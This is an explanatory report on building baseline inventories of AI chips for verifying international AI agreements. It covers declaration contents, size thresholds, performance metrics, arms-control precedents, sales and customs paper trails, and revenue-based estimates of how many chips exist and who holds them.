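# Baseline Inventories of AI Chips: What to Declare, How to Check It, and What Waiting Costs

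## What a baseline inventory of AI chips is and why its date matters

An AI chip is a processor built mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models. Examples include Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors, Google's Tensor Processing Units and Huawei's Ascend series. Companies install thousands of them in data centres because a single chip would take far too long to do the arithmetic a leading model needs. A baseline inventory is a first record of these chips on a given date, listing their type, location and holder, from which later changes can be counted.

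Interest in such an inventory comes from proposals for international limits on AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways for states to check on one another. They knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips then in existence, only of public estimates, many of them very uncertain.

### Why treaty drafters count computing power

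Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", which chips provide. Data and algorithms can be copied in secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can put verifiable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects.

Regulators can also calculate how much computing power a model will need before it exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants AI development halted until it is safe. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Their draft therefore limits the number of floating-point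 operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and puts runs above 10^22 under supervision.

The link from operations to chips is a multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 10^15 operations a second when running at half its peak speed in low numerical precision. Sixteen of them would take about a week to reach the supervised level and two years to reach the banned one. A hundred thousand would pass the banned level in under three hours. Nobody can tell whether a rival could break the limit quickly without knowing how many chips it holds.

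Scher and Thiergart call the computing power used for initial training a highly imperfect proxy for danger, because risk can also come from later adjustments to a model or from running it.

### From designer to data centre

Several companies handle an AI chip before it reaches a data centre. One company, most often Nvidia, designs the circuit. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuit onto silicon. The foundry for the most advanced processors is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. After the unit is tested, a server maker such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro or Lenovo builds it into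 a server, often with eight AI chips, and the server goes to a data centre directly or through a distributor.

In 2025 a few companies dominated parts of the AI chip supply chain. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips and TSMC made around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips were made with versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants could run, and two or three companies dominated high-bandwidth memory. The main exception was China, which had an emerging domestic supply chain that already produced some notable AI chips. In-house chips are another exception, because they may never be sold to an outside buyer. Amazon, for example, puts its Trainium chips in its own data centres.

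Most of the handovers produce records, such as an order, an invoice, a shipping document, and a customs entry if the goods cross a border. An inventory of chips can use these records, but an inventory of data centres mostly cannot, which is partly why Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips first and monitoring buildings second. Fewer than 20 factories fabricate the leading AI chips, whereas the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and non-AI work accounts for more than 80 per cent of the power those data centres use. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. With improved methods of distributed training, twenty such sites linked together might do the work of one conspicuous site with 100,000 chips.

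### Declarations and the two ways they go wrong

An inventory normally starts with declarations, which are formal statements by a firm or state of the chips it holds, though paper trails also help inspectors. States have used declarations in arms control for a century. The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed their capital ships and the tonnage of each, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed under the 1991 START I treaty to share the locations of their declared strategic arms.

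The MIRI draft follows that pattern. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would submit a register of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and would then update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, had sketched a similar system of chip accounts that also covered chipmaking machines. He offered it as an illustration of what could work and said it was not a policy suggestion.

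A declaration is correct if everything in it is as stated, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a company declares 4,000 chips at three sites. Inspectors can visit the sites and ask to see chips with randomly chosen serial numbers. If every chip they ask for is there, they have good evidence that the declaration is correct, but almost none about whether the company owns a fourth site. To find that out, they need information from outside the declaration, such as the seller's records or a tip from a former employee.

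Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification in much the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their two tasks are checking a party's declared uses of computing power and ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

Nuclear inspection has a far better record of safeguarding declared material than of finding what states leave undeclared. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the standard safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while those safeguards were in force, and the safeguards alone did not reveal them. Iraq ran its programme in buildings next to ones it had declared. In North Korea, the IAEA's initial inspections found that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed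 in its opening declaration.

### The stock account

After the baseline date, an inventory stays current through a sum that accountants apply to any warehouse:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Each year's closing stock becomes the next year's opening stock. Retirements are chips that have permanently left use. They need proof, because an owner could report a working chip as scrap. The MIRI draft therefore treats broken and surplus chips as functional until officials certify their destruction. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out, so only production and retirements change the total.

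Suppose a country called Norland has 10,000 AI chips on the baseline date but declares only 8,000, perhaps because nobody recorded who bought a bankrupt firm's servers. Even if Norland records every later change correctly, the 2,000 missed chips remain in use and undeclared.

| | Production | Imports | Exports | Retirements | Stock on paper | Actual stock | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
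| Baseline date | | | | | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| End of year 1 | 500 | 4,000 | 300 | 1,200 | 11,000 | 13,000 | 2,000 |
| End of year 2 | 800 | 5,000 | 400 | 1,400 | 15,000 | 17,000 | 2,000 |
| End of year 3 | 1,000 | 6,500 | 500 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 | 2,000 |

Three years of flawless records do not remove the error, because the error in the closing stock equals the error in the opening stock plus any errors in the recorded flows. It goes away only if someone recounts the chips or as the missed chips wear out. AI chips typically last only a few years.

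The gap shrinks as a share of the actual stock, from 20 per cent to about 9. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so the old ones would still need to be found even if new chips soon far outnumbered them. On their assumptions about speed, 2,000 missing H100s could reach the banned level of training in about six days, however many declared chips Norland had. The danger also grows as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls about threefold each year. If that pace held for three years, 2,000 chips could train a model that would have needed 54,000 at the start.

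The baseline's date also determines what an auditor can infer from a discrepancy. Suppose an auditor counts every chip in Norland at the end of year 3 and finds 22,000, but the records show 20,000. The unaccounted difference is 2,000 chips. The poor opening count may have missed them, or smugglers may have brought them in last month, and Norland's government can always claim that the count missed them. If the opening count had been accurate, the auditor would know that the gap arose after the baseline date and could search three years of shipments for the source.

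### The argument for counting early

Some researchers conclude that tracking should begin well before any agreement is in sight. Put as premises, the case for an early count runs like this:

1. Any later limit on AI computing power needs an opening figure for the chips that already exist.
2. Today most AI chips come from a few makers, and their sales leave records.
3. With time, those records will thin out and production will spread to more makers.
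4. A count made later will therefore be less accurate than one made soon.

No single work makes this argument in this form. Most of its parts come from three works, which all argue for an early start, but not all for the same reason.

The need for an opening figure has the strongest support. Scher and Thiergart describe the basic method as locating the chips at an initial point and then keeping them under watch. Scher and colleagues build the same idea into their 120-day register. Baker is more guarded, arguing that verified chip accounts would help with certain agreements but would not be enough. The need could lapse if engineers develop secure controls inside the chips, because an authority might then govern a chip remotely without knowing where it is. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that such controls were at least two years away.

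All three agree that the AI chip supply chain is narrow. Baker counts this as an advantage over the nuclear case, where uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are spread across many places. Scher and colleagues would collect sales data for the previous few years from chip makers, distributors and server companies, and they expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some stage.

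The claim that things will get worse rests mainly on the MIRI draft. Its drafters argue that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely hardware is to spread and supply bottlenecks are to loosen. They also think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but might appear once governments understood the stakes. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that alternative ways of producing chips may become viable, and they urged governments to watch H100 resales closely during 2025. These points concern hardware and suppliers. Whether records are also lost over time is a separate factual question that depends on how long companies keep invoices and what happens to their files when they close.

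As for the conclusion, each work recommends starting something early. Baker wants states to build an initial, incomplete verification system, with legal powers that let them close its gaps quickly once there is political will. His model is the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors and took decades to extend to undeclared sites. This argument rests on precedent and would hold even if chip records lasted forever. Scher and Thiergart list the tracking of existing chips among the measures that need substantial work in advance, so their concern is largely lead time. Scher and colleagues come closest to the fourth line. They include tracking among the steps governments could begin at once, and they want national authorities to be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before any agreement takes effect. They say inaction will make comprehensive tracking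 harder, but they do not estimate how many chips a later count would miss.

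## What the declaration should list

An early count is worth having only if people can still use it years later, when chips have changed hands and the limits under discussion may be different. Whether they can depends largely on what the declarations record.

### Which chips count

A Google TPU is easy to classify because it does little except AI. Graphics processors are harder, because people also use them for games, film effects and scientific computing. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their draft relies on capacity instead. It covers any chips that someone could configure to train or run AI, once enough of them are together.

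American export officials decide which chips to control by measured performance and intended purpose. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), set its main limit at a "total processing performance" (TPP, explained below) of 4,800. It also controls some weaker chips that have high performance for their silicon area. Chips below 4,800 are exempt if the maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, which exempts most gaming cards. The weakness of this test is that buyers can still put those cards in data centres.

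*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, covers only purpose-built AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards for later research. People who defend a narrow list usually argue that other hardware is too inefficient to matter. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk estimated that training the language model GPT-3 in a month would take about 10,000 MacBook Pros. The laptops would cost $24 million, at a time when training GPT-3 in the normal way cost less than $1 million. But Scher and Thiergart warn that people might one day pool gaming cards to train AI, as cryptocurrency miners already pool hardware. They also warn that monitoring consumer cards would raise serious privacy problems.

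In a baseline, omitting a chip is worse than listing one unnecessarily, because officials can quickly delete a needless entry but may never find an unlisted chip. This favours a broad definition for hardware in data centres, with an exemption for hardware in private homes.

### Counting chips or computing power

The simplest unit is the chip itself, which an inspector can count. But chips differ widely in speed. *AI Chip Users* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, treats a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 at a stated numerical precision.

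The Bureau's alternative is TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do each second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second (2 × MacTOPS) on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

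Multiplying by bit length stops makers from raising a chip's score just by using shorter numbers. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and one that does 600 trillion at 8 bits both score 4,800. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. The formula excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

The table gives the makers' peak speeds, in trillions of operations a second, for five real chips.

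| Chip | Speed at 16 bits | Speed at 8 bits | TPP | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 | 4,992 | 80 |
| AMD MI250X | 383 | 383 | 6,128 | 128 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,824 | 80 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,824 | 141 |

The MI250X is faster than the A100 at 16 bits but slower at 8 bits, because it runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16. Scher and colleagues define an H100e by 16-bit speed or TPP, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed wherever a chip supports it. A company with 10,000 MI250Xs therefore holds about 3,900 H100e by the first definition and 1,900 by the second.

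TPP also leaves out memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 has far more memory and can run larger models. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within American limits, has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but more memory. In January 2026 the Bureau added memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves to and from memory, to its test. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Applicants must also state each chip's memory capacity, peak power and the speed of its connections to other chips.

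People also get the arithmetic wrong. Introl, a company that serves data centres, gave the H200's 16-bit speed as 989.5 trillion operations a second in *BIS Reverses Course*, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. But its article *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* put the TPP at about 18,500. Even a correct figure can mislead without its unit, because in the MIRI draft 15,824 is both the TPP of one H100 and the combined speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of operations a second.

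The safest declaration therefore gives the exact model and number of chips. Anyone can use these to calculate TPP, H100e or some later unit, and to recalculate if the definition changes. An H100e total alone doesn't show which chips were counted. Totals are still useful as a cross-check, especially since American exporters must already give each item's total TPP on a licence application, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

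The declaration also needs to define what counts as one chip. The MI250X has two pieces of silicon in a single package and shows up in software as two processors, so one honest owner could declare 1,000 chips and another 2,000 for the same hardware. Counting packages avoids this discrepancy.

### The smallest holding to declare

A set of chips can exceed the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100e in either computing speed or memory. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in sixteen H100s. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the threshold and don't exceed it, but two servers with eight H200s each do, because they have the same speed and more memory. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small sets of chips.

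Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together over a network, or if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so a threshold at that size exempts nearly all private individuals. It also keeps undeclared clusters too small to reach the banned level of training quickly.

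Other proposals start higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four set thresholds. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licences starting at 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would start at 10^18, or about 1,000.

A higher threshold leaves more computing power undeclared. If the threshold were 1,000 H100e, an owner could lawfully leave twenty unconnected sites of 900 H100s undeclared, then link them. Together the 18,000 chips could reach the level banned by the MIRI draft in about 15 hours, or somewhat longer if the links between sites were slow. Under the 16-H100e threshold, the owner would have to spread the same chips across 1,125 sites. Adding up each owner's holdings across all sites would close most of this gap at any threshold.

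A lower threshold means more paperwork and weaker checks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100e, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100e. Many hold no AI chips, but someone would have to confirm that. Small sites are also hard to spot, since 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container. Scher and colleagues expect even their own threshold to be hard to enforce, though they say it might have to fall to 8 H100e. They also consider a staged version in which sites above 100,000 H100e declare within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30 days. However, this would give smaller holders more time to hide chips.

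The size threshold for declaring chips should probably be lower than the threshold for inspections, because smaller holdings become dangerous as algorithms improve. If a government counts only sites above 10,000 H100e today and later needs to control those above 1,000, it will have no baseline for the sites in between. Small holders could file a much shorter form that lists only the chip model, number of chips, owner and address.

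### Owner, operator and user

A full entry would have nine fields: model, serial number, site, legal owner, operator, main user, date acquired, seller and status. Makers already put unique numbers on their chips, and the essay in Asterisk proposed using those numbers to build a registry that would also track damaged and retired chips. Baker and colleagues explain that a chip sits on a circuit board, the board in a server, and the server in a cluster. Each may have its own number, and a repair can change one without changing the others, so the form has to specify which number to report.

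An inspector can get the model, serial number and site from the hardware at any time. The seller and acquisition date can be found only in records and people's memories, so a late count would be most likely to miss them.

The owner, operator and user of a chip are often three different parties. The owner has legal title, the operator runs the servers, and the user decides what they compute. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly used chips they rented from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A company that owns chips may also be unable to use all of them for its own AI work. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, cannot use much of Google's computing power because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other work.

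Borders complicate this further. Suppose Larch Leasing, a company in Norland, owns 20,000 chips. Pike Cloud runs them in a data centre in Sudland, and Tern Labs of Westland rents most of them over the internet. Norland would declare the chips if states had to list what their companies own, while Sudland would declare them if states had to list what is on their territory. If the two states follow different rules, the chips may be declared twice or not at all. Under either rule, Westland would not declare them, even though its company decides what most of them do.

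The MIRI draft makes each state responsible for clusters within its jurisdiction. Counting by territory makes sense because inspectors visit buildings, but the entry should also name any foreign owner or user so that other states can match it with their own records. American officials already ask for some of this under the Bureau's 2026 rule, which requires applicants for case-by-case review to list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or one of five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

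Users can change by the hour, so the declaration could define the main user as the customer with the most chip-hours over the previous 90 days, the longest interval the MIRI draft allows between updates. Declaring the main user is worth the effort because outsiders can rarely identify it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI often has to infer users' computing power from spending or electricity, and it calls many of the results substantially uncertain.

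### The cut-off date and chips that are not in use

All declarations should describe the same moment, because a chip that moves between two reporting dates could be counted twice or not at all. Even then, the seller and the buyer may both leave a server out of a year-end count if it leaves the factory on 30 December and arrives on 4 January. A simple remedy is for the seller to list each chip until the buyer signs for it. The MIRI draft would also require 14 days' notice of every transfer, which would let officials know which chips were in transit.

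The declaration should count chips in warehouses, since their owner can install them later. The MIRI draft covers any large enough set of chips in one place, whether or not they are plugged in. Broken chips also stay on the register, and owners may not salvage or sell parts from them without permission. A status field can show whether each chip is installed, stored, in transit or broken. Destroyed chips leave the count, but their destruction certificates stay on file.

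Unfinished chips are easier to overlook. A die, the piece of silicon that carries the processor's circuits, cannot do AI work until a packaging plant joins it to memory, so a register of clusters leaves it out. The MIRI draft deals with dies and memory separately, by monitoring production. But a state could build up a stock of parts before monitoring begins. The number of chips it could then assemble is the smaller of two figures:

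- usable dies ÷ dies per chip
- memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip

A declaring party with 60,000 usable dies and 240,000 memory stacks could make 40,000 chips of a design that takes one die and six stacks, because the memory would run out first. A short annex listing the dies and memory stacks at each plant would include those potential chips in the baseline.

### What arms-control declarations record

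Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, list objects. The 1987 INF Treaty abolished both sides' intermediate- and shorter-range ground-launched missiles. Its data exchange gave the number of missiles and launchers of each type at each site as of 1 November 1987, counting deployed and non-deployed ones separately. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, kept that distinction and gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier.

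Under nuclear safeguards, states declare the amount and location of all the nuclear material on their territory, as Baker describes. A state's initial report to the IAEA records the material by weight, as it stood on the last day of the month in which the safeguards agreement took effect.

Finished AI chips suit the missile format because each is a separate object with its own number, and the "non-deployed" category can cover chips in boxes. Dies and memory stacks fit the safeguards format better because they can be declared as quantities held at a plant. Neither format helps with listing users, because chips, unlike missiles, can be rented by the hour.

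### One site at three levels of detail

The table describes the invented site in Sudland at three levels of detail. The first gives totals, the second groups similar chips into batches, and the third lists each chip on its own line. The table shows only one of those lines.

| Field | Totals | Batches | Single chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and number | 20,000 AI chips, about 18,600 H100e | 12,000 H100s, 6,000 H200s, 2,000 A100s | H100, serial number 40718823 |
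| Site | Eastern Sudland | Street address, halls 1 to 3 | Hall 2, rack 14, server 3, slot 5 |
| Legal owner | Not given | Larch Leasing, Norland | Larch Leasing, lease 77 |
| Operator | Pike Cloud | Pike Cloud, Sudland | Pike Cloud, Sudland |
| Main user | Not given | Tern Labs, Westland | Tern Labs, with rental dates |
| Date acquired | Not given | A100s in 2022, H100s in 2024, H200s in 2025 | 14 March 2024 |
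| Seller | Not given | Two named server makers | Delmar Servers, invoice 20418 |
| Status | Not given | 19,200 installed, 500 boxed, 300 broken | Installed |

A rival would learn little from the totals. A site this size draws nearly 20 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts. A checker could compare the declared capacity with the site's electricity use and add that capacity to a national total, but could not trace any of the chips to a sale.

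A rival would learn from the batches how modern the equipment is, how fast Pike Cloud has been buying, and roughly how much computing power Tern Labs can use. It would also have an address to spy on or attack. These are real risks, though Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. In return, a checker could compare each batch with the server makers' sales for that year, count the chips hall by hall, and see whether Norland has declared the same chips.

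The full list would expose much more, including the site's layout, Pike Cloud's hardware supply routes and, over several updates, how often its chips fail. But only the full list lets a checker ask to see a particular chip, match it with the maker's records, or notice the same serial number at two sites, though a forger could still copy genuine serial numbers onto other hardware. States could exchange the batch entries and leave the full list with the operator, perhaps as a sealed declaration that fixes its contents on the baseline date and lets inspectors open individual lines later.

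## Tracing chips through sales and customs records

An inspector who opens one line of Pike Cloud's sealed list would naturally compare it with the orders, invoices and permits from the chip's sale and shipment. The companies involved keep nearly all of these records private, so anyone without legal powers has to work from company accounts and trade statistics.

### One server's paper trail

Server 3 in rack 14 holds eight H100s, including the one with serial number 40718823. Some months before that chip reached Sudland in March 2024, Nvidia ordered wafers from TSMC. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a foundry prints chips, and it has room for about 60 H100 dies. TSMC numbers each wafer and records which dies pass their electrical tests, but the chips have no serial numbers yet. A memory maker such as SK Hynix fills a separate order for high-bandwidth memory, five stacks for each H100.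 After packaging, the processor goes onto a circuit board with a serial number that an operator can read from the label or through software.

Nvidia ships the boards to the server maker, Delmar Servers, normally with a list of their serial numbers. Delmar scans the boards during assembly, so its build record links eight board numbers to one server's number. Later sales papers tend to omit the chips' own numbers. Invoice 20418 may give only the server's number, or only a model name and a quantity.

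The route is often longer than this. Interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, Georgetown University's research centre on technology and security, explained that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. He was describing openings for smugglers, but each extra sale also means that an auditor has to obtain files from another company, which may know only its own buyer.

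Governments hold two of the records, export licences and customs entries. An American export licence, where the sale needs one, specifies the buyer, end user, model and quantity, but it only permits the sale and doesn't prove delivery. Crawford (2026) says in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* that some of the Nvidia chips officials approved for China may never have shipped. A customs entry is better evidence because it records goods crossing a border, along with their product code, value and weight.

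Support logs begin once the server is running. If an H100 fails and Pike Cloud makes a warranty claim, it sends in the board's serial number and an address for the replacement. Nvidia may then learn for the first time where a chip it sold to Delmar ended up. But these logs cover only owners who ask for help, which smugglers have good reason to avoid doing.

| Record | Who holds it | Chip serial numbers? | Who else can see it |
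|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer order and test results | TSMC, Nvidia | No, only wafer numbers and die positions | Investors see TSMC's revenue totals |
| Memory order | Memory maker and its customer | No, only batch numbers | Investors see revenue totals |
| Packaging and final test | Packaging plant, Nvidia | Yes, or a number Nvidia can match to one | Normally nobody |
| Vendor shipment and invoice | Nvidia, server maker | Usually, for each board | Auditors and tax officials; investors see revenue totals |
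| Server build record | Server maker | Yes, linked to the server's number | Sometimes the buyer |
| Distributor and reseller invoices | Each seller and its buyer | Sometimes; more often the server's number | Auditors and tax officials |
| Export licence | Exporter, Bureau of Industry and Security | Normally no | Other American agencies |
| Customs entry | Trader, customs agency | Normally no | The public sees totals by product and country, and in some places single shipments |
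| Warranty and support log | Nvidia or server maker | Yes | The customer |
| Asset register | Data-centre operator | Yes, with rack position | Owner, and sometimes lenders and insurers |

An auditor with legal powers could link these records, from Nvidia's shipping list through Delmar's build record and the invoices to Pike Cloud's asset register. The chain is most likely to break between the server maker and the data centre, where records of serial numbers become patchy and small resellers may close. Even American export officials don't have the full chain readily available. Feldgoise said they look for smuggled chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad, but he did not mention a register of serial numbers.

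### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI has built a public count of the world's AI chips without any of the private records. For Nvidia, it starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue. Nvidia splits its data-centre sales into networking (cables and switches) and compute (chips and servers, plus a little software and cloud rental). Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year ending January 2025. Epoch counts 95 to 99 per cent of compute revenue as hardware.

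The next job is to split that money by chip model, mostly on the strength of what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They said, for example, that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, made up nearly 70 per cent of data-centre compute revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025. Then comes a division:

chips of one model = hardware revenue × that model's share ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia publishes no price list for these chips, so the institute gathers prices from news reports and analysts and works with ranges.

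| Chip | Period | Assumed price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | from late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 (later Blackwell) | from mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

When a chip count is estimated from sales revenue, uncertainty about the price makes the count uncertain too. For example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in spring 2025, which is about 354,000 chips at $13,000 each or 460,000 at $10,000.

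A server with eight H100s costs about 38 per cent more than the eight chips alone. When Nvidia sells the complete server, its revenue includes that extra money, so dividing revenue by chip price overstates the number of chips sold. The effect is probably modest, since one 2023 article put Nvidia's own servers at a fifth of its data-centre revenue. Epoch's researchers allow for it by widening the price ranges.

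Epoch AI combines these ranges using a Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as a price or a chip model's share of revenue, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI reports the median result as the headline figure and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the interval.

Nvidia has supplied one good test of the method. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 6 million Blackwells outside China. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell has two, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million for the same period, about 8 per cent too high and 15 per cent too low. The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which the model put at 6.84 million against Nvidia's 7 million. They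 cancel less well in computing power, because a Blackwell is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the missing 460,000 Blackwells equal about a million H100e.

The test is also weaker than it looks for the older chips. The researchers based their price range for the H100 and H200 partly on Huang's statement, so their estimate was not independent of it. His figure of $100 billion for sales of those chips also doesn't fit well with the $126 billion they get by splitting up Nvidia's reported revenue. Rounding could explain much of the gap, as could server parts and a cheaper data-centre chip, the L40, that the model leaves out.

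Factory capacity provides a separate check on estimates of chip sales. Epoch AI also estimates how many advanced wafers, how much packaging and how much high-bandwidth memory the chip designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It converts chip sales into the parts they would have needed, shifts them back in time to allow for manufacturing, adjusts for unsold stock, and compares the result with what suppliers could make. If a sales estimate requires more packaging than the world had, it must be wrong. Supply therefore sets an upper limit on the count, but a loose one if some of it went to other uses.

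### How many chips there are

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100e. In April, Epoch AI described 1 million H100e as around 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, so that total was probably nearer 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million counts chips, not H100e. The two figures are almost the same by coincidence, because slow chips such as the H20 roughly offset fast ones such as the Blackwells.

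If the total could be off by as much as the Blackwell estimate was from Huang's numbers, the range would be about 17 to 23 million H100e. This range is a rule of thumb with no statistical basis.

The total also doesn't quite match the stock account's definition of a stock. It adds up sales since 2022, so it includes chips that have since failed or been scrapped, but leaves out unsold chips in vendors' warehouses. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, so some of the chips in the total are still on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI notes that installation can then take weeks or months.

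None of this matters much yet, because most of the chips are so new that their invoices should still be easy to find. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock, measured in H100e, tripled during 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* covers a more recent year, in which capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that pace, a stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would exceed 50 million by the end of 2026, and chips less than a year old would provide more than half of the computing power in a baseline taken then.

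### From the total to the owners

Dividing the total among owners takes more guesswork. Nvidia gives investors only the combined share of its largest customers. In the quarter ending in January 2026, the top five (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle) accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that share among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-centre products made up about 88 per cent of revenue in 2024, and the cloud companies presumably bought little else from Nvidia, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales comes to about 21 per cent. The same calculation gives Meta 11 per cent, and Amazon and Google 8 per cent each.

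The shares must then match Nvidia's own statements. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to large cloud companies, a group that excludes Meta. The estimates for Microsoft, Amazon and Google added up to only 37 per cent, and Oracle could hardly account for the other 13. The researchers therefore raised Amazon and Google to about 9 per cent and gave Oracle 7 or 8.

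For Meta, they looked at capital spending. If its share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11 per cent, Nvidia equipment would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget in 2025, just when the company was spending heavily on AI, so they raised the share to about 13 per cent. They also made a small adjustment because the biggest buyers pay lower prices and get more chips for a given share of revenue. The figure for xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is based instead on the capacity of its data centres.

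Companies rarely publish numbers that could be used to check these estimates. Meta is an exception. In January 2024 it said it planned to buy 340,000 chips of the H100 generation that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it had met its plan, so its purchases for that year remain uncertain by over 100,000 chips.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the five companies, counting their in-house chips, together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Their share may not have kept rising, because customers other than these five led Nvidia's growth in the January 2026 quarter. However, the cloud companies' in-house chips, covered in the next section, would tend to raise it.

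The other 29 per cent, nearly 6 million H100e, belongs to Chinese buyers, xAI and a large category called "Other", which nobody has fully broken down. In the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 22 per cent of the chips have no named owner.

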